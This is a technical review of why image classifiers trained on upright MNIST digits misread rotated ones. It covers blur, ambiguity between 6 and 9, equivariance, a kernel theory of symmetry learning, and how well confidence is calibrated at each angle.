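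Most published misreadings are single examples. The ResNet-50 in *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* mistook a rotated 9 for a 5, a rotated 1 for a 2 and a rotated 8 for a 6. These examples show that such errors happen, but measuring how often they happen requires a confusion matrix, a table that counts how many times the network gives each answer for each true digit.

*Improving Deep Ensembles by Estimating Confusion Matrices* (Kuzin, Isupova and colleagues, 2025) includes such tables for two networks at 60°. The networks had the same design and training, but their errors differ substantially. When the first network predicts a 3, it is very probably right, but when the second does, the digit is almost as likely to be a 4 as a 3.

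How a network trained on upright digits reads a 4 at 60° seems to depend on chance differences in training, such as its random initial weights, and evidently not on the training data alone. A confusion matrix from a single network is therefore a poor guide to which digits convolutional networks in general confuse at that angle. A paper that reports errors by digit should average over several networks and show how much they vary.

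Kuzin and colleagues tried to exploit these differences by combining networks in groups of three. They compared five ways of merging the answers, some of which estimate how reliable each network is on each digit. All five had similar accuracy from 0° to 180°, so accounting for each network's weaknesses did not reduce the drop in accuracy with rotation.

### Blur and lost information

Part of the fall in accuracy might come from the test images rather than the classifier, for example from the blur that interpolation adds to a rotated digit.

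If blur caused the fall in accuracy, the curve would repeat every 90°. A turn of 120° is a turn of 30° followed by an exact quarter-turn, which only moves pixels. Images at 30°, 120°, 210° and 300° therefore have the same blur, but ResNet-50's accuracy on them is 91.9%, 29.7%, 51.1% and 35.2%. Even if blur caused the entire 7.6-point loss at 30° and an equal loss at 120°, about 62 of the 70 points lost at 120° would remain unexplained.

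Rotating an image by 90° requires no interpolation, yet the two vision transformers in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* scored 18.7% and 3.0% at that angle. Their images were also 224 pixels wide, eight times the width of an MNIST image, so interpolation softened the strokes far less at other angles. Their accuracy still fell faster than ResNet-50's. One transformer's accuracy rose slightly, from 15.1% at 75° to 18.7% at 90°, which could reflect the sharper image at 90°, but the other's kept falling over the same 15°. The paper attributes the rise to digits that look the same after a half-turn, which is a weak explanation for a rise at a quarter-turn.

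Karella and colleagues measured this more directly by designing a network whose output hardly depends on orientation. They trained it on upright digits only, so its training included no interpolated images. It classified 98.9% of upright digits correctly and about 98.5% at every other angle they list. For this network, blur and all other effects of rotation together lowered accuracy by about 0.4 points.

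Karella and colleagues built on an older design that had an accuracy gap of about 13 points between upright digits and digits at 45°, where they expect the image grid to cause the most trouble. Enlarging the image and the filters cut the gap to about 7 points, and restricting each feature map to a circle cut it to about 1. The test digits stayed the same, so about 12 of the 13 points came from the older network. They suspect that interpolation may prevent further improvement. An ordinary network could be more sensitive to blur than theirs, but the comparison between 30° and 120° already limits how much that can matter for ResNet-50.

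Classifiers trained on rotated digits recognize most of them correctly. Training cannot recover information that is missing from the image, so information lost in rotation cannot be a main cause of the fall in accuracy. *Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) lists error rates on mnist-rot of 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network and about 2% for networks with built-in symmetry.

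Quiroga and colleagues tested whether an upright-trained network still carries the information needed to identify rotated digits. They kept most of its layers fixed and retrained selected ones on rotated digits. Retraining a layer near the end restored the accuracy. The earlier layers had learned only from upright digits, but their output still contained enough information to identify rotated ones once a later layer had learned to use it. Retraining only the last layer worked less well, perhaps because the layer before it had discarded some of that information. Most of the information was thus present in the image and the early layers, but the upright-trained network failed to use it.

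### When a turned 6 is a 9

Changed labels are harder to rule out as a cause of the fall. A network that answers 9 for an upside-down 6 may have read the image correctly, but the test counts that answer as an error. Part of the measured fall would then come from the scoring rather than the classifier.

Confusion between rotated 6s and 9s can explain only a small part of the fall in accuracy, because the two digits make up about a fifth of MNIST. Suppose all of them exchange labels near 180°, and the network always gives the exchanged answer. Counting those answers as correct would raise its accuracy there by 20 points, from about 37% to 57%. If the exchange applied anywhere within 60° of upside down, it would add at most 7 points to the average over the full circle, compared with a fall of about 55 points. It would add nothing around 90°, where accuracy is lowest, because a 6 on its side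 has not turned into an upright 9.

Differences in handwriting also distinguish most rotated 6s from 9s. For example, many people write a 9 with a straight stem and a 6 with a curved one. If the two digits were identical apart from orientation, a classifier given both at every angle could only guess between them and would get half of them wrong, or about 10% of all digits. The ordinary network's error rate on mnist-rot was half that, counting mistakes on all ten digits.

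The network of Karella and colleagues gives a tighter limit. Its output hardly depends on orientation, so it would do no better than chance on truly ambiguous 6s and 9s, even when they are upright. Its error rate on upright digits is only 1.06%. If all those errors were confusions between 6 and 9, and it got half of the ambiguous digits wrong, then ambiguous digits would make up about 2% of the test set, or roughly one in ten of the 6s and 9s.

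These limits concern the label the writer intended, which a network may recover from small handwriting habits. They don't determine what a reader should answer. A person who sees an upside-down 6 on its own, with nothing to show which way up the page is, may reasonably call it a 9. A benchmark that marks 9 wrong here rewards a classifier for detecting how people draw the stems of their digits.

To train the model that estimates angles, Meidler and colleagues built a dataset in which one digit can have several correct orientations. They started from the 60,000 MNIST training digits and made copies of each at 90°, 180° and 270°. They kept a copy only if a classifier trained on roughly upright digits assigned it to any digit class with at least 0.9999 confidence. They then turned every remaining image by a random angle. The dataset has 82,483 images, so 22,483 of the 180,000 turned copies, or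 about one in eight, passed the test. The model learned from the extra copies that a 0, 1, 8 or 6 can have more than one correct angle.

The idea suits a rotation benchmark, but the high confidence threshold can admit plain mistakes as well as truly ambiguous digits, which are all that Meidler and colleagues expect it to admit. The ResNet-50 in *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* classified a rotated 1 as a 2 with confidence that rounded to 100%. A copy like that would pass the threshold even if no person would read it as a 2. For a classification benchmark, people should decide which rotated digits have a second valid label, preferably without knowing the original one.

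Some experiments avoid the problem by leaving out the 9s. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) does this for digits at random angles, and *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) does it for digits turned in steps of 45°. Removing one digit of the pair is enough, because an upside-down 6 then has only one available label. But the resulting accuracy isn't comparable with one for all ten digits, because having nine classes raises the chance level to 11.1% and the task no longer includes unrelated mistakes such as reading a 9 as a 5.

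It is better to train on all ten digits and separate the results afterwards. At each angle, a paper can report accuracy on all ten digits, accuracy on the eight digits other than 6 and 9, and how often the network answered 9 for a 6 and 6 for a 9. For the eight-digit accuracy, the network should still be free to answer 6 or 9, since calling a rotated 2 a 6 is an ordinary error. If the two accuracies differ only near 180°, and exchanges between 6 and 9 account for the difference, the likely cause is that the rotation changed the correct label. A difference at 45° or 90° needs another explanation, because a 6 at those angles is not yet a 9.

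## Why convolutional networks do not recognise digits at new angles

The networks that Quiroga and colleagues trained on upright digits kept most of the information needed to identify a rotated digit but did not use it. One cause is that convolution handles shifts in position but not rotations. Another is that upright training digits provide no evidence about the right answer at other angles. Rotated examples of other digits could provide that evidence, but ordinary networks make little use of it.

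### Equivariance and invariance

Write $x$ for an image, $g$ for a transformation such as a shift or a rotation, and $gx$ for the transformed image. A classifier $f$ is invariant to the transformation if its answer stays the same for every image:

$$f(gx) = f(x).$$

A layer $\Phi$ is equivariant if its output changes in a matching way:

$$\Phi(gx) = g'\,\Phi(x),$$

where $g'$ is the corresponding transformation of the feature maps. Invariance is the special case in which $g'$ changes nothing. A digit classifier needs an invariant answer, since a 4 remains a 4 when it moves or turns. Its early layers should be equivariant instead. The arrangement of strokes distinguishes one digit from another, and a layer that discarded position and orientation immediately would lose that arrangement.

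Convolution is equivariant to shifts. Moving the image $F$ by $t$ gives a new image with the value $F(X - t)$ at each position $X$. With this image, the filter formula becomes

$$\sum_P W(P)\,F(X_0 + P - t) = \Phi(X_0 - t),$$

which is the old feature map moved by $t$. Pooling and the edges of the frame make this only approximately true of a whole network. If the network then averages each map over all its positions, as Mo and Zhao's does, the position of the digit hardly affects the answer.

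Rotation is different. Let $R$ be a rotation about the centre of the frame, so that the rotated image has the value $F(R^{-1}X)$ at $X$. The filter's response to it is

$$\sum_P W(P)\,F(R^{-1}X_0 + R^{-1}P) = \sum_Q W(RQ)\,F(R^{-1}X_0 + Q),$$

where $Q = R^{-1}P$. The position $R^{-1}X_0$ is where this patch of the digit lay before the rotation, so the responses move round with the digit, as they should. But the weights are now $W(RQ)$ instead of $W(Q)$. They belong to the same filter turned by the same angle in the opposite direction. Filtering a rotated digit therefore gives the rotated feature map of a differently oriented filter, which the network may not have. The equation is exact for quarter-turns and approximate at other angles, where the turned positions fall between pixels.

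The 3×3 filter described earlier, with 2s in its middle column and −1s on either side, gives 6 over an upright stroke one pixel wide. If the stroke moves three pixels to the right, the filter still gives 6, three pixels further right. If the stroke turns by 90°, the filter gives 0, and only a filter with its 2s in the middle row would give 6. The response is already 0 at 45°, where the stroke passes through one cell of each column and the sum is −1 + 2 − 1.

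A network trained on upright digits may well have a filter for horizontal strokes, since upright 5s and 7s contain them. But later filters combine the responses of earlier ones, and one that helps to identify a 7 might respond to a horizontal stroke above a sloping one. To treat a 7 on its side in the same way, the network would need another filter that combines rotated versions of both strokes in a rotated arrangement, and similar counterparts in every later layer. Training on upright digits does not push the network to develop these filters, although some networks have them by design.

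### How far the strokes move

Rotating an image by $\theta$ moves a pixel at distance $r$ from the centre a straight-line distance of $2r\sin(\theta/2)$. The table gives this distance in pixels for a point halfway to the edge of an MNIST digit and for one near the edge.

| Distance from centre | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
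| 10 pixels | 2.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 20.0 |

MNIST strokes are only a few pixels wide. Rotating a digit by 15° moves a stroke near the edge by 2.6 pixels, roughly its own width, so it may still overlap its old position. At 45° the stroke moves 7.7 pixels and no longer overlaps it. In a network with two pooling steps, neighbouring values in the final maps are four pixels apart in the input image, so pooling can absorb much of the smaller movement but not the larger one. Accuracy falls most steeply between about 30° and 60°, where strokes near the edge move 5 to 10 pixels.

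A convolutional network's tolerance to shifts can't make up for rotation, because rotation moves opposite sides of the digit in opposite directions, and no single shift of the whole image can return all the strokes to their original positions. Even where a stroke passes through the centre and hardly moves, its orientation changes, which changes each filter's response to it.

### What upright digits leave undetermined

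Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training images. Suppose two networks give identical outputs for every upright digit, but only one classifies digits correctly at 90°. Their training errors are equal, so training does not favour the better one. A network's answers at 90° therefore depend on its design and on chance differences in training, which would explain why Kuzin and colleagues' two networks made such different errors.

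Training on more upright digits would not solve the problem, because hardly any of them look like a digit on its side. A network needs some other reason to treat a digit and its rotated version alike, such as training data in which other digits appear at many angles and each keeps its label.

### One digit without its upright pose

Perin and Deny (2025), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether networks can learn about rotation from some objects and apply it to others. They compare this to a child who handles toys from every side but sees heavy furniture from only a few. After learning what turning does to a toy, the child should recognise a chair in an unfamiliar position.

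They copied every MNIST digit at $N$ equally spaced angles around the circle, then withheld all the upright images of one class, such as the 5s. A random 90% of the remaining images formed the training set, and the other 10% formed an ordinary test set. The withheld upright 5s formed a second test set. The networks therefore trained on nine classes at all $N$ angles and on the 5s at every angle except upright. These 5s included most of the rotated copies of the withheld images, so the networks had trained on the same handwriting at other angles.

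Perin and Deny compared three kinds of network:

- A fully connected network with hidden layers of 512 and 128 units.
- A convolutional network with layers of 24 and 32 filters, followed by two fully connected layers.
- A small vision transformer with 4×4 patches.

Perin and Deny trained each of the three networks for 20 passes through the data and repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class. With eight angles, 45° apart, the networks were about as accurate on the ordinary test images as on the training images, but considerably less accurate on the withheld upright digits. Training for more than 1,000 passes did not help. They tried this because of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later.

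Accuracy on the withheld digits rose with the number of angles, and all three networks succeeded once the angles were dense enough. They could do this without any general knowledge of rotation. With 24 angles, for example, the nearest training copies would be 15° away on either side, a rotation that moves a stroke near the edge by only 2.6 pixels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's networks classified about 99% of digits correctly at the inner angles of RotatedMNIST, where the nearest training images were also 15° away on either side and no class had training images at the test angle. If networks had learned a rule about rotation from the other nine classes, they should have succeeded with eight angles too.

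The average over the ten incomplete classes needs careful interpretation because some digits make the test easier and others make it harder. An upright 0, 1 or 8 looks much like its own upside-down copy, which remains in the training set. An upright 6 can look like an upside-down 9, which the training set labels as 9. The training data also contain no upright 5s, so a network that learned to detect orientation could rule out 5 for every upright image without making any training errors. Part of the low accuracy may therefore come from the pattern of missing images rather than an inability to learn rotation.

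### Transfer from large classes to small ones

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) avoid this artificial gap in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* They used Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and rotated every training image once by a random angle. They then removed images until 7,864 remained, with 4,828 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. The large classes show how rotation changes a character, and it changes characters in the small classes in the same way.

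To measure invariance, they rotated test images again and compared the network's probabilities before and after. For an image $x$ with probabilities $p_k$ and a rotated version with probabilities $q_k$, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The measure is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Zhou and colleagues averaged it over the test images of each class. They repeated the experiment with 30 training sets, shuffling which classes were large and which were small.

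The networks' predictions changed more under rotation for classes with few training images than for classes with many. Showing the small classes more often late in training reduced the difference but didn't remove it. Repeating images doesn't add new angles. Five images spread around the circle leave gaps of 72° on average, however often they are repeated, while 4,828 images give about 13 per degree.

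Small classes also had fewer original character images, which alone could have made their predictions less stable. Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving every class the same number of originals and adding only transformed copies to the large classes. The pattern remained, so the variety of transformations within a class mattered more than the number of originals.

Networks could transfer some invariances when a separate model learned the transformation. Zhou and colleagues trained an image generator on all the classes, without class labels, and used it to produce varied copies of the training images. For changes in background brightness, this raised the average accuracy per class from 42.2% to 50.0%. They did not try it with rotation because they knew of no generator of this kind that had learned to rotate images. They also did not explain why ordinary classifiers transfer invariances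 so poorly.

### Predicting a label from similar images

Perin and Deny offer a possible explanation based on kernel regression, a method that predicts an image's label from its similarity to the training images. A kernel $k(x, x')$ is a function that measures the similarity of two images. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for an image $x$ is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x),$$

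where the $x_i$ are the training images. The method chooses the coefficients $\alpha_i$ so that the prediction for every training image equals its label. A positive prediction for a new image means the first class, and a negative one means the second.

In the limit of infinitely wide layers, and with suitably scaled initial weights, a neural network trained by gradient descent on the squared error makes the same predictions as kernel regression. The network's design determines the kernel, known as the neural tangent kernel. In this limit, the kernel does not change during training, so the network cannot learn a new measure of similarity from the data.

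Kernels can also be equivariant or invariant. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) calls a kernel equivariant under a rotation $O$ if $k(Ox, Ox') = k(x, x')$, and invariant if $k(x, Ox') = k(x, x')$. A network with a fully connected first layer has an equivariant kernel, so the similarity between two digits stays the same when both are turned together but can change a lot when only one is turned. Perin and Deny prove that simple convolutional networks also have an equivariant kernel for quarter-turns, because their random initial filters are equally likely to have any of the four orientations. The network needs an invariant kernel to reliably recognise a digit at a missing angle.

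### The error on a missing view

Rotating one digit from each of two classes to $N$ angles gives $2N$ images. If the list of images alternates between the classes, the labels run +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. The matrix $K$ contains the similarities between all pairs of images, in the same order. The derivation assumes that $K$ is circulant, which means that each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry returning to the front.

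Now leave out the first image, whose correct label is +1, and let $\mu$ be the prediction for it. Adding this image to the training set with the label $\mu$ would change nothing, since the method already predicts $\mu$ there. The image's coefficient would therefore be 0. The coefficients for all $2N$ images are $K^{-1}\tilde{y}$, where $\tilde{y}$ is the list of labels with $\mu$ in first place, so

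$$(K^{-1}\tilde{y})_1 = 0.$$

Let $y$ be the list of correct labels and $\varepsilon = 1 - \mu$ the error of the prediction. The two lists differ only in the first entry, by $\varepsilon$, which gives

$$(K^{-1}y)_1 = \varepsilon\,(K^{-1})_{11}.$$

The circulant pattern makes both sides simple. Multiplying $K$ by the alternating list $y$ gives the same list scaled by a number $\lambda_N$, one of the matrix's eigenvalues. Multiplying by $K^{-1}$ therefore divides the list by $\lambda_N$, and the left-hand side is $\lambda_N^{-1}$. On the right, every diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$ has the same value, which is the average of $\lambda^{-1}$ over all $2N$ eigenvalues. The error is then

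$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle},$$

where the angle brackets denote that average. Perin and Deny call this the spectral error. The prediction is $1 - \varepsilon$, so the method classifies the missing view correctly if $\varepsilon$ is less than 1 and wrongly if it is more than 1.

The numerator is small when the two classes are easy to tell apart, because $\lambda_N$ grows as images of the same digit become more similar to each other than to the other digit. The denominator is large when the angles are closely spaced, because neighbouring images are then nearly identical and some eigenvalues are close to 0. A missing view is therefore easier to classify if the classes are far apart or the angles are closely spaced. Both conditions depend only on how similar the images are, and the formula has no term for whether a rule about rotation holds in the other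 class.

### Two digits at two angles

The smallest useful case has four images, with two digits each shown at 0° and 180°. Let every image have a similarity of 1 to itself, $a$ to both images of the other digit, and $b$ to the other view of the same digit. If the images are ordered so that the digits alternate, the first row of $K$ is $(1, a, b, a)$. The eigenvalues are $1 + 2a + b$, $1 - b$ (twice) and $\lambda_N = 1 - 2a + b$.

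If the two digits look more alike than the two views of one digit, say with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, the eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The error on a missing view is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1/0.2}{\tfrac14\left(1/2.6 + 2/0.6 + 1/0.2\right)} = \frac{5}{2.18} = 2.29.$$

The prediction is −1.29, so the method assigns the missing view to the wrong digit. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.6$, the eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, and

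$$\varepsilon = \frac{1/1.0}{\tfrac14\left(1/2.2 + 2/0.4 + 1/1.0\right)} = \frac{1}{1.61} = 0.62.$$

The prediction is now 0.38, which is correct. The two views have to be more similar to each other than the two digits are. With $a = 0.6$, $b$ must be above about 0.67, partly because the training set contains two images of the other digit and only one of the digit in question.

The same arithmetic shows how little the method learns from the other digit's rotation. Without the other digit's 180° image in training, the method has no example of a digit keeping its label when turned, and its prediction for the missing upright view is $(b - a)/(1 - a)$, which is −0.50 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. Putting the image back lowers the predictions to −1.29 and 0.38. The example makes the prediction worse in both cases because the method counts it only as one more image with the opposite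 label.

Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

### From the formula to trained networks

Perin and Deny tested the formula on pairs of MNIST digits at eight angles, with one image missing. The rotated versions of an image form its orbit. The derivation requires the orbits of the two digits to alternate evenly, but those of real digits do not. For example, a nearly round 0 changes little when it turns, so its orbit is smaller than that of a digit with ink far from the centre. Perin and Deny therefore made $K$ circulant by averaging the entries for all pairs of images the same number of places apart in the list. They acknowledge that nothing justifies this step in advance.

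The formula nonetheless agreed well with the exact kernel regression errors, averaged over the two digits, for fully connected networks with one and five hidden layers and for a convolutional network with a fully connected last layer. The formula also gave roughly the right errors for a trained network of ordinary width. Among the fully connected networks, $\lambda_N$ increased with the distance between the average images of the two orbits, and $\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle$ increased as the orbits became smaller.

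Extending the formula to several examples of each digit required further approximation. Perin and Deny took 13 digits per class and averaged the errors over all pairs from different classes. With two classes, the result still showed which sets of digits were harder, but no longer matched the size of the errors. With all ten classes, they counted a prediction as correct only if it favoured the right class over each of the others. The resulting accuracy rose with the number of angles, much as it did for a trained network with two hidden layers. Neither rose suddenly, as it might if a network had learned a rule about rotation.

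One comparison of shifts with rotations used digits that moved sideways and reappeared at the opposite edge of the frame. A convolutional network with a fully connected last layer generalised poorly to a shift missing from its training data, because that layer has separate weights for each position. A network that averaged each feature map over all positions had zero error, because its kernel assigns every shifted copy of a digit the same similarity to any given image. Averaging does not guarantee this for rotation, because it removes the position of a filter's response, but the response still depends on the filter's orientation.

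### Cases the theory does not settle

Networks that average their final maps did much better on rotated digits than this argument suggests. On Perin and Deny's pairs of digits at eight angles, their errors were very low, though not zero, and the formula was less accurate for them than for the other networks. Perin and Deny have no full explanation, but they suspect that small patches of a digit remain similar when it turns, and that averaging lets the network use this similarity. A version whose filters did not overlap misclassified some pairs, so the way the network samples the patches may matter too.

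The convolutional network that failed on withheld upright digits in the main experiment had fully connected layers at the end, so the result may not extend to networks that average their final maps. Mo and Zhao's network does average its final maps, and it still misread most rotated digits after training only on upright ones, so averaging is not enough in that case. But it might help a network that has already trained on a digit at seven other angles.

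The assumption of infinite width is a more general limitation. In networks of ordinary size, the kernel changes during training, often quickly in the first few passes and in ways that suit the task. Perin and Deny found that their theory described such networks well on rotated MNIST, but they do not rule out that a symmetry could be learned with other networks, datasets or initial weights. Their conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries is therefore well supported for small networks on digits but less certain elsewhere.

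A kernel that adapts to the data can learn a symmetry in at least one setting. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) studied addition of two numbers from 0 to 60, where 61 is subtracted if the sum is 61 or more. The answer stays the same if the two numbers are swapped, or if one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1. Their method fits the training sums, measures which changes in the input most affect its predictions, adjusts the kernel accordingly and fits again. After training on a random half of all the sums, it answered the other half perfectly, and its adjusted kernel reflected these symmetries.

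The method could also fail completely on a larger training set. When Tomàs and colleagues withheld only the 61 sums of a number with itself, accuracy on those sums was 0%. Every sum left in the training set had its mirror image there too, as 3 + 8 has 8 + 3. Moving one random sum out of the training set broke this pattern and raised accuracy to 98% with one type of kernel. Another type needed 200 such moves to reach 91%. Moving sums out in mirrored pairs did not help, however many they moved.

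Failure on one choice of missing examples is thus weak evidence that a method can never learn a symmetry. The same caution applies to Perin and Deny's experiment, which always withheld one angle from one class. But the arithmetic result does not show that image classifiers can learn rotation in the same way, because the arithmetic task has an exact symmetry and gives each number its own input, whereas rotation changes hundreds of pixels at once. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers became more equivariant than convolutional networks after training on transformed copies of their data, but those copies show the network the transformation directly, so it does not have to infer it from other classes.

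### Learning a rotation step

A follow-up from Deny's group, *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (Dinh and Deny, 2026), adds a separate mechanism for rotation. Dinh and Deny placed MNIST digits on random checkerboard backgrounds and rotated them in steps of 36°, leaving out the 9s because they could be confused with rotated 6s. They trained on all the remaining digits at only the five angles from −72° to 72°, then tested around the full circle.

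The network converts an image into a list of 70 numbers. Multiplying this list by a matrix, called the operator, represents turning the image by one step. During training, the network receives two copies of a digit and the number of steps each has been turned. It applies the inverse of the operator to each copy's list once for every step that copy was turned, and training penalises any difference between the two results. A classifier learns to identify the digit from the corrected list.

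The operator represents one step of rotation, so repeating it can represent turns larger than any in training. The network isn't given a test image's angle, so it tries every possible number of steps and chooses the one that brings the list closest to stored examples in their standard position. Without the operator, the same network was accurate within the training range, but its accuracy fell sharply beyond it. With the operator, accuracy was nearly the same at every angle, whether Dinh and Deny specified the operator in advance or the network learned it, though accuracy varied slightly more with the learned operator.

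The network had much more guidance than an ordinary classifier gets from labelled images. It received the number of steps for every training image, and even the learned operator had to return a list to its starting point after 70 repetitions. Dinh and Deny also observed some loss of accuracy outside the training range and have no theory of how far a learned operator remains reliable. Nobody has yet shown that such methods work beyond the training range on large, complex image datasets.

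## Whether classifiers lower their confidence on rotated digits

A system that reads digits on forms can use a classifier that misreads rotated ones, provided its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, because the system can then pass those digits to a person. An accuracy curve doesn't show whether confidence is low on those digits. Two networks may each get 40% of digits right at 60°, while one makes its mistakes with 95% confidence and the other with 40%. The ResNet-50 read a rotated 1 as a 2 with nearly 100% confidence, so a system using it would not have passed that digit to a person.

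### Measures of confidence and calibration

Confidence depends only on the largest softmax probability, while entropy uses all ten:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

It is 0 when one digit has all the probability and $\ln 10$, or 2.30, when all ten are equally likely. Neither measure needs the correct label. The Brier score does. With $y_k = 1$ for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2,$$

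which runs from 0 for a certain and correct answer to 2 for a certain and wrong one. Some papers divide it by the number of classes.

Suppose two classifiers both read a rotated 4 as a 9:

| | Confident error | Unsure error |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 90% for 9, 10% for 4 | 40% for 9, 30% for 4, 30% for 7 |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Entropy | 0.33 | 1.09 |
| Brier score | 1.62 | 0.74 |

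Giving every digit a probability of 10% would score 0.90. The unsure error is better than that and the confident one much worse.

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it gets 80% of digits right among those it classifies with 80% confidence. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the experimenter sorts the $N$ test images into bins $B_s$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

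$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|.$$

If a classifier has 90% confidence on each of 100 rotated digits and gets 40 right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.50. If its confidence on each digit were 40% instead, its ECE would be 0. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the ECE is average confidence minus accuracy.

A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. One that ignored the image and always assigned each digit a probability equal to its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also use the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities.

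### The LeNet experiment

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether methods for estimating uncertainty still work when the test data differ from the training data. For MNIST, they used a LeNet with two layers of 3×3 filters, 32 in the first and 64 in the second, followed by two fully connected layers. They trained it on upright digits for 20 epochs and repeated each experiment ten times. A fully connected network showed similar trends.

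The code that Google Research released rotates test digits by 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. A separate test shifts the digits sideways by 2 to 26 pixels, and pixels that leave the frame on one side reappear on the other. This second test is hardest in the middle of its range, because a 14-pixel shift cuts a centred digit in half, while a 26-pixel shift in a 28-pixel frame is the same as a 2-pixel shift the other way.

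The main methods in the comparison were:

- Plain softmax, with no adjustment.
- Temperature scaling, which divides all ten scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. The experimenter chooses $T$ on unrotated digits held back from training.
- Dropout, which switches off random units during training and again at test time, then averages the probabilities over many random choices (300 here).
- An ensemble of ten networks, trained from different random starting weights, whose probabilities are averaged.
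- Variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight instead of a single value. At test time it draws 300 sets of weights and averages the resulting probabilities.

The last three methods rely on disagreement between different networks or different draws of the weights. Their predictions should agree on upright digits and differ more at angles outside the training range, where averaging them lowers the confidence.

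Accuracy fell for every method as the shift grew, and the accuracy curves were hard to tell apart, but the Brier scores differed. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits but by far the best Brier score under large shifts. It had the lowest confidence overall, and its high-confidence predictions were correct more often than those of the other methods.

Good calibration on upright digits did not carry over to shifted ones. Temperature scaling had a worse Brier score under shift than nearly every method except plain softmax. This is expected because it uses one value of $T$ for all images, while an upright digit with a 99% chance of being read correctly needs a small $T$ and a digit at 60° needs a much larger one. Adjusting $T$ also doesn't change the order of the ten scores, so it can't correct wrong answers.

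Ovadia and colleagues also tested the networks on notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, so no digit is a correct answer. Most methods still made predictions with high confidence and low entropy.

### Confidence at each angle

*Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2020) gives values at each rotation angle for ResNet-18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50. The figures for VOGN, the variational method in the comparison, have no error margins, probably because they come from a single run.

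| Angle | Accuracy, plain | ECE, plain | ECE, ensemble | ECE, VOGN | Brier, plain | Brier, ensemble | Brier, VOGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 15° | 98% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 30° | 90% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 45° | 65% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 60° | 37% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
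| 75° | 21% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 1.37 | 1.29 | 0.95 |

The ensemble and VOGN stay within about five points of the plain network's accuracy at every angle, much as in Ovadia and colleagues' experiment.

If the plain network is overconfident in every bin at the larger angles, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 95% at 30°, 88% at 45°, and 85% at both 60° and 75°. Between 60° and 75°, its accuracy drops by another 16 points while its confidence stays about the same. The softmax depends only on differences between class scores, and training on upright digits does nothing to make those differences small at other angles.

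At 75°, average confidence is 85%, but only 21% of the digits are classified correctly. An average that high requires at least 70% of the digits to have confidence above 50%, even if all of those are at 100%. So at least 49% of the test digits are misclassified with more than 50% confidence.

VOGN is underconfident on upright digits and overconfident on heavily rotated ones. At 0° its accuracy is 99% but its average confidence is only about 89%, so it would send many digits it had read correctly to a person for checking. At 75° its confidence is about 49%, more than twice its accuracy. Its ECE is 0.01 at 45°, where underconfidence turns into overconfidence, so a test at that angle alone would make it look almost perfectly calibrated. Its confidence falls by about 40 points between 0° and 75°, compared with 15 for the plain network, so it isn't just less confident by the same amount at every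 angle.

By 75° of rotation, all three methods have a worse Brier score than the 0.90 they would get by assigning every digit a probability of 10%.

Daxberger and colleagues' method treats only 42,438 of the network's 11.2 million weights as uncertain. It similarly gives up some calibration on upright digits for better calibration on rotated ones. Its ECE is 0.05 on upright digits, where the plain network's is 0.00, and 0.25 at 60°, about half the plain network's. They also tried ensembles of up to 55 networks. The gains levelled off at around 15 networks, and at large rotations no ensemble matched their method in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit.

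A classifier's confidence on rotated digits can become more appropriate without any change in accuracy. In *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification* (2023), Lin, Watson and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on upright digits and tested them on digits rotated in steps of 10° up to 180°, with ten repetitions. They added a training penalty that pulls the predictions towards a distribution favouring no digit. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty left error rates unchanged but improved the log-likelihood, with larger gains at larger angles.

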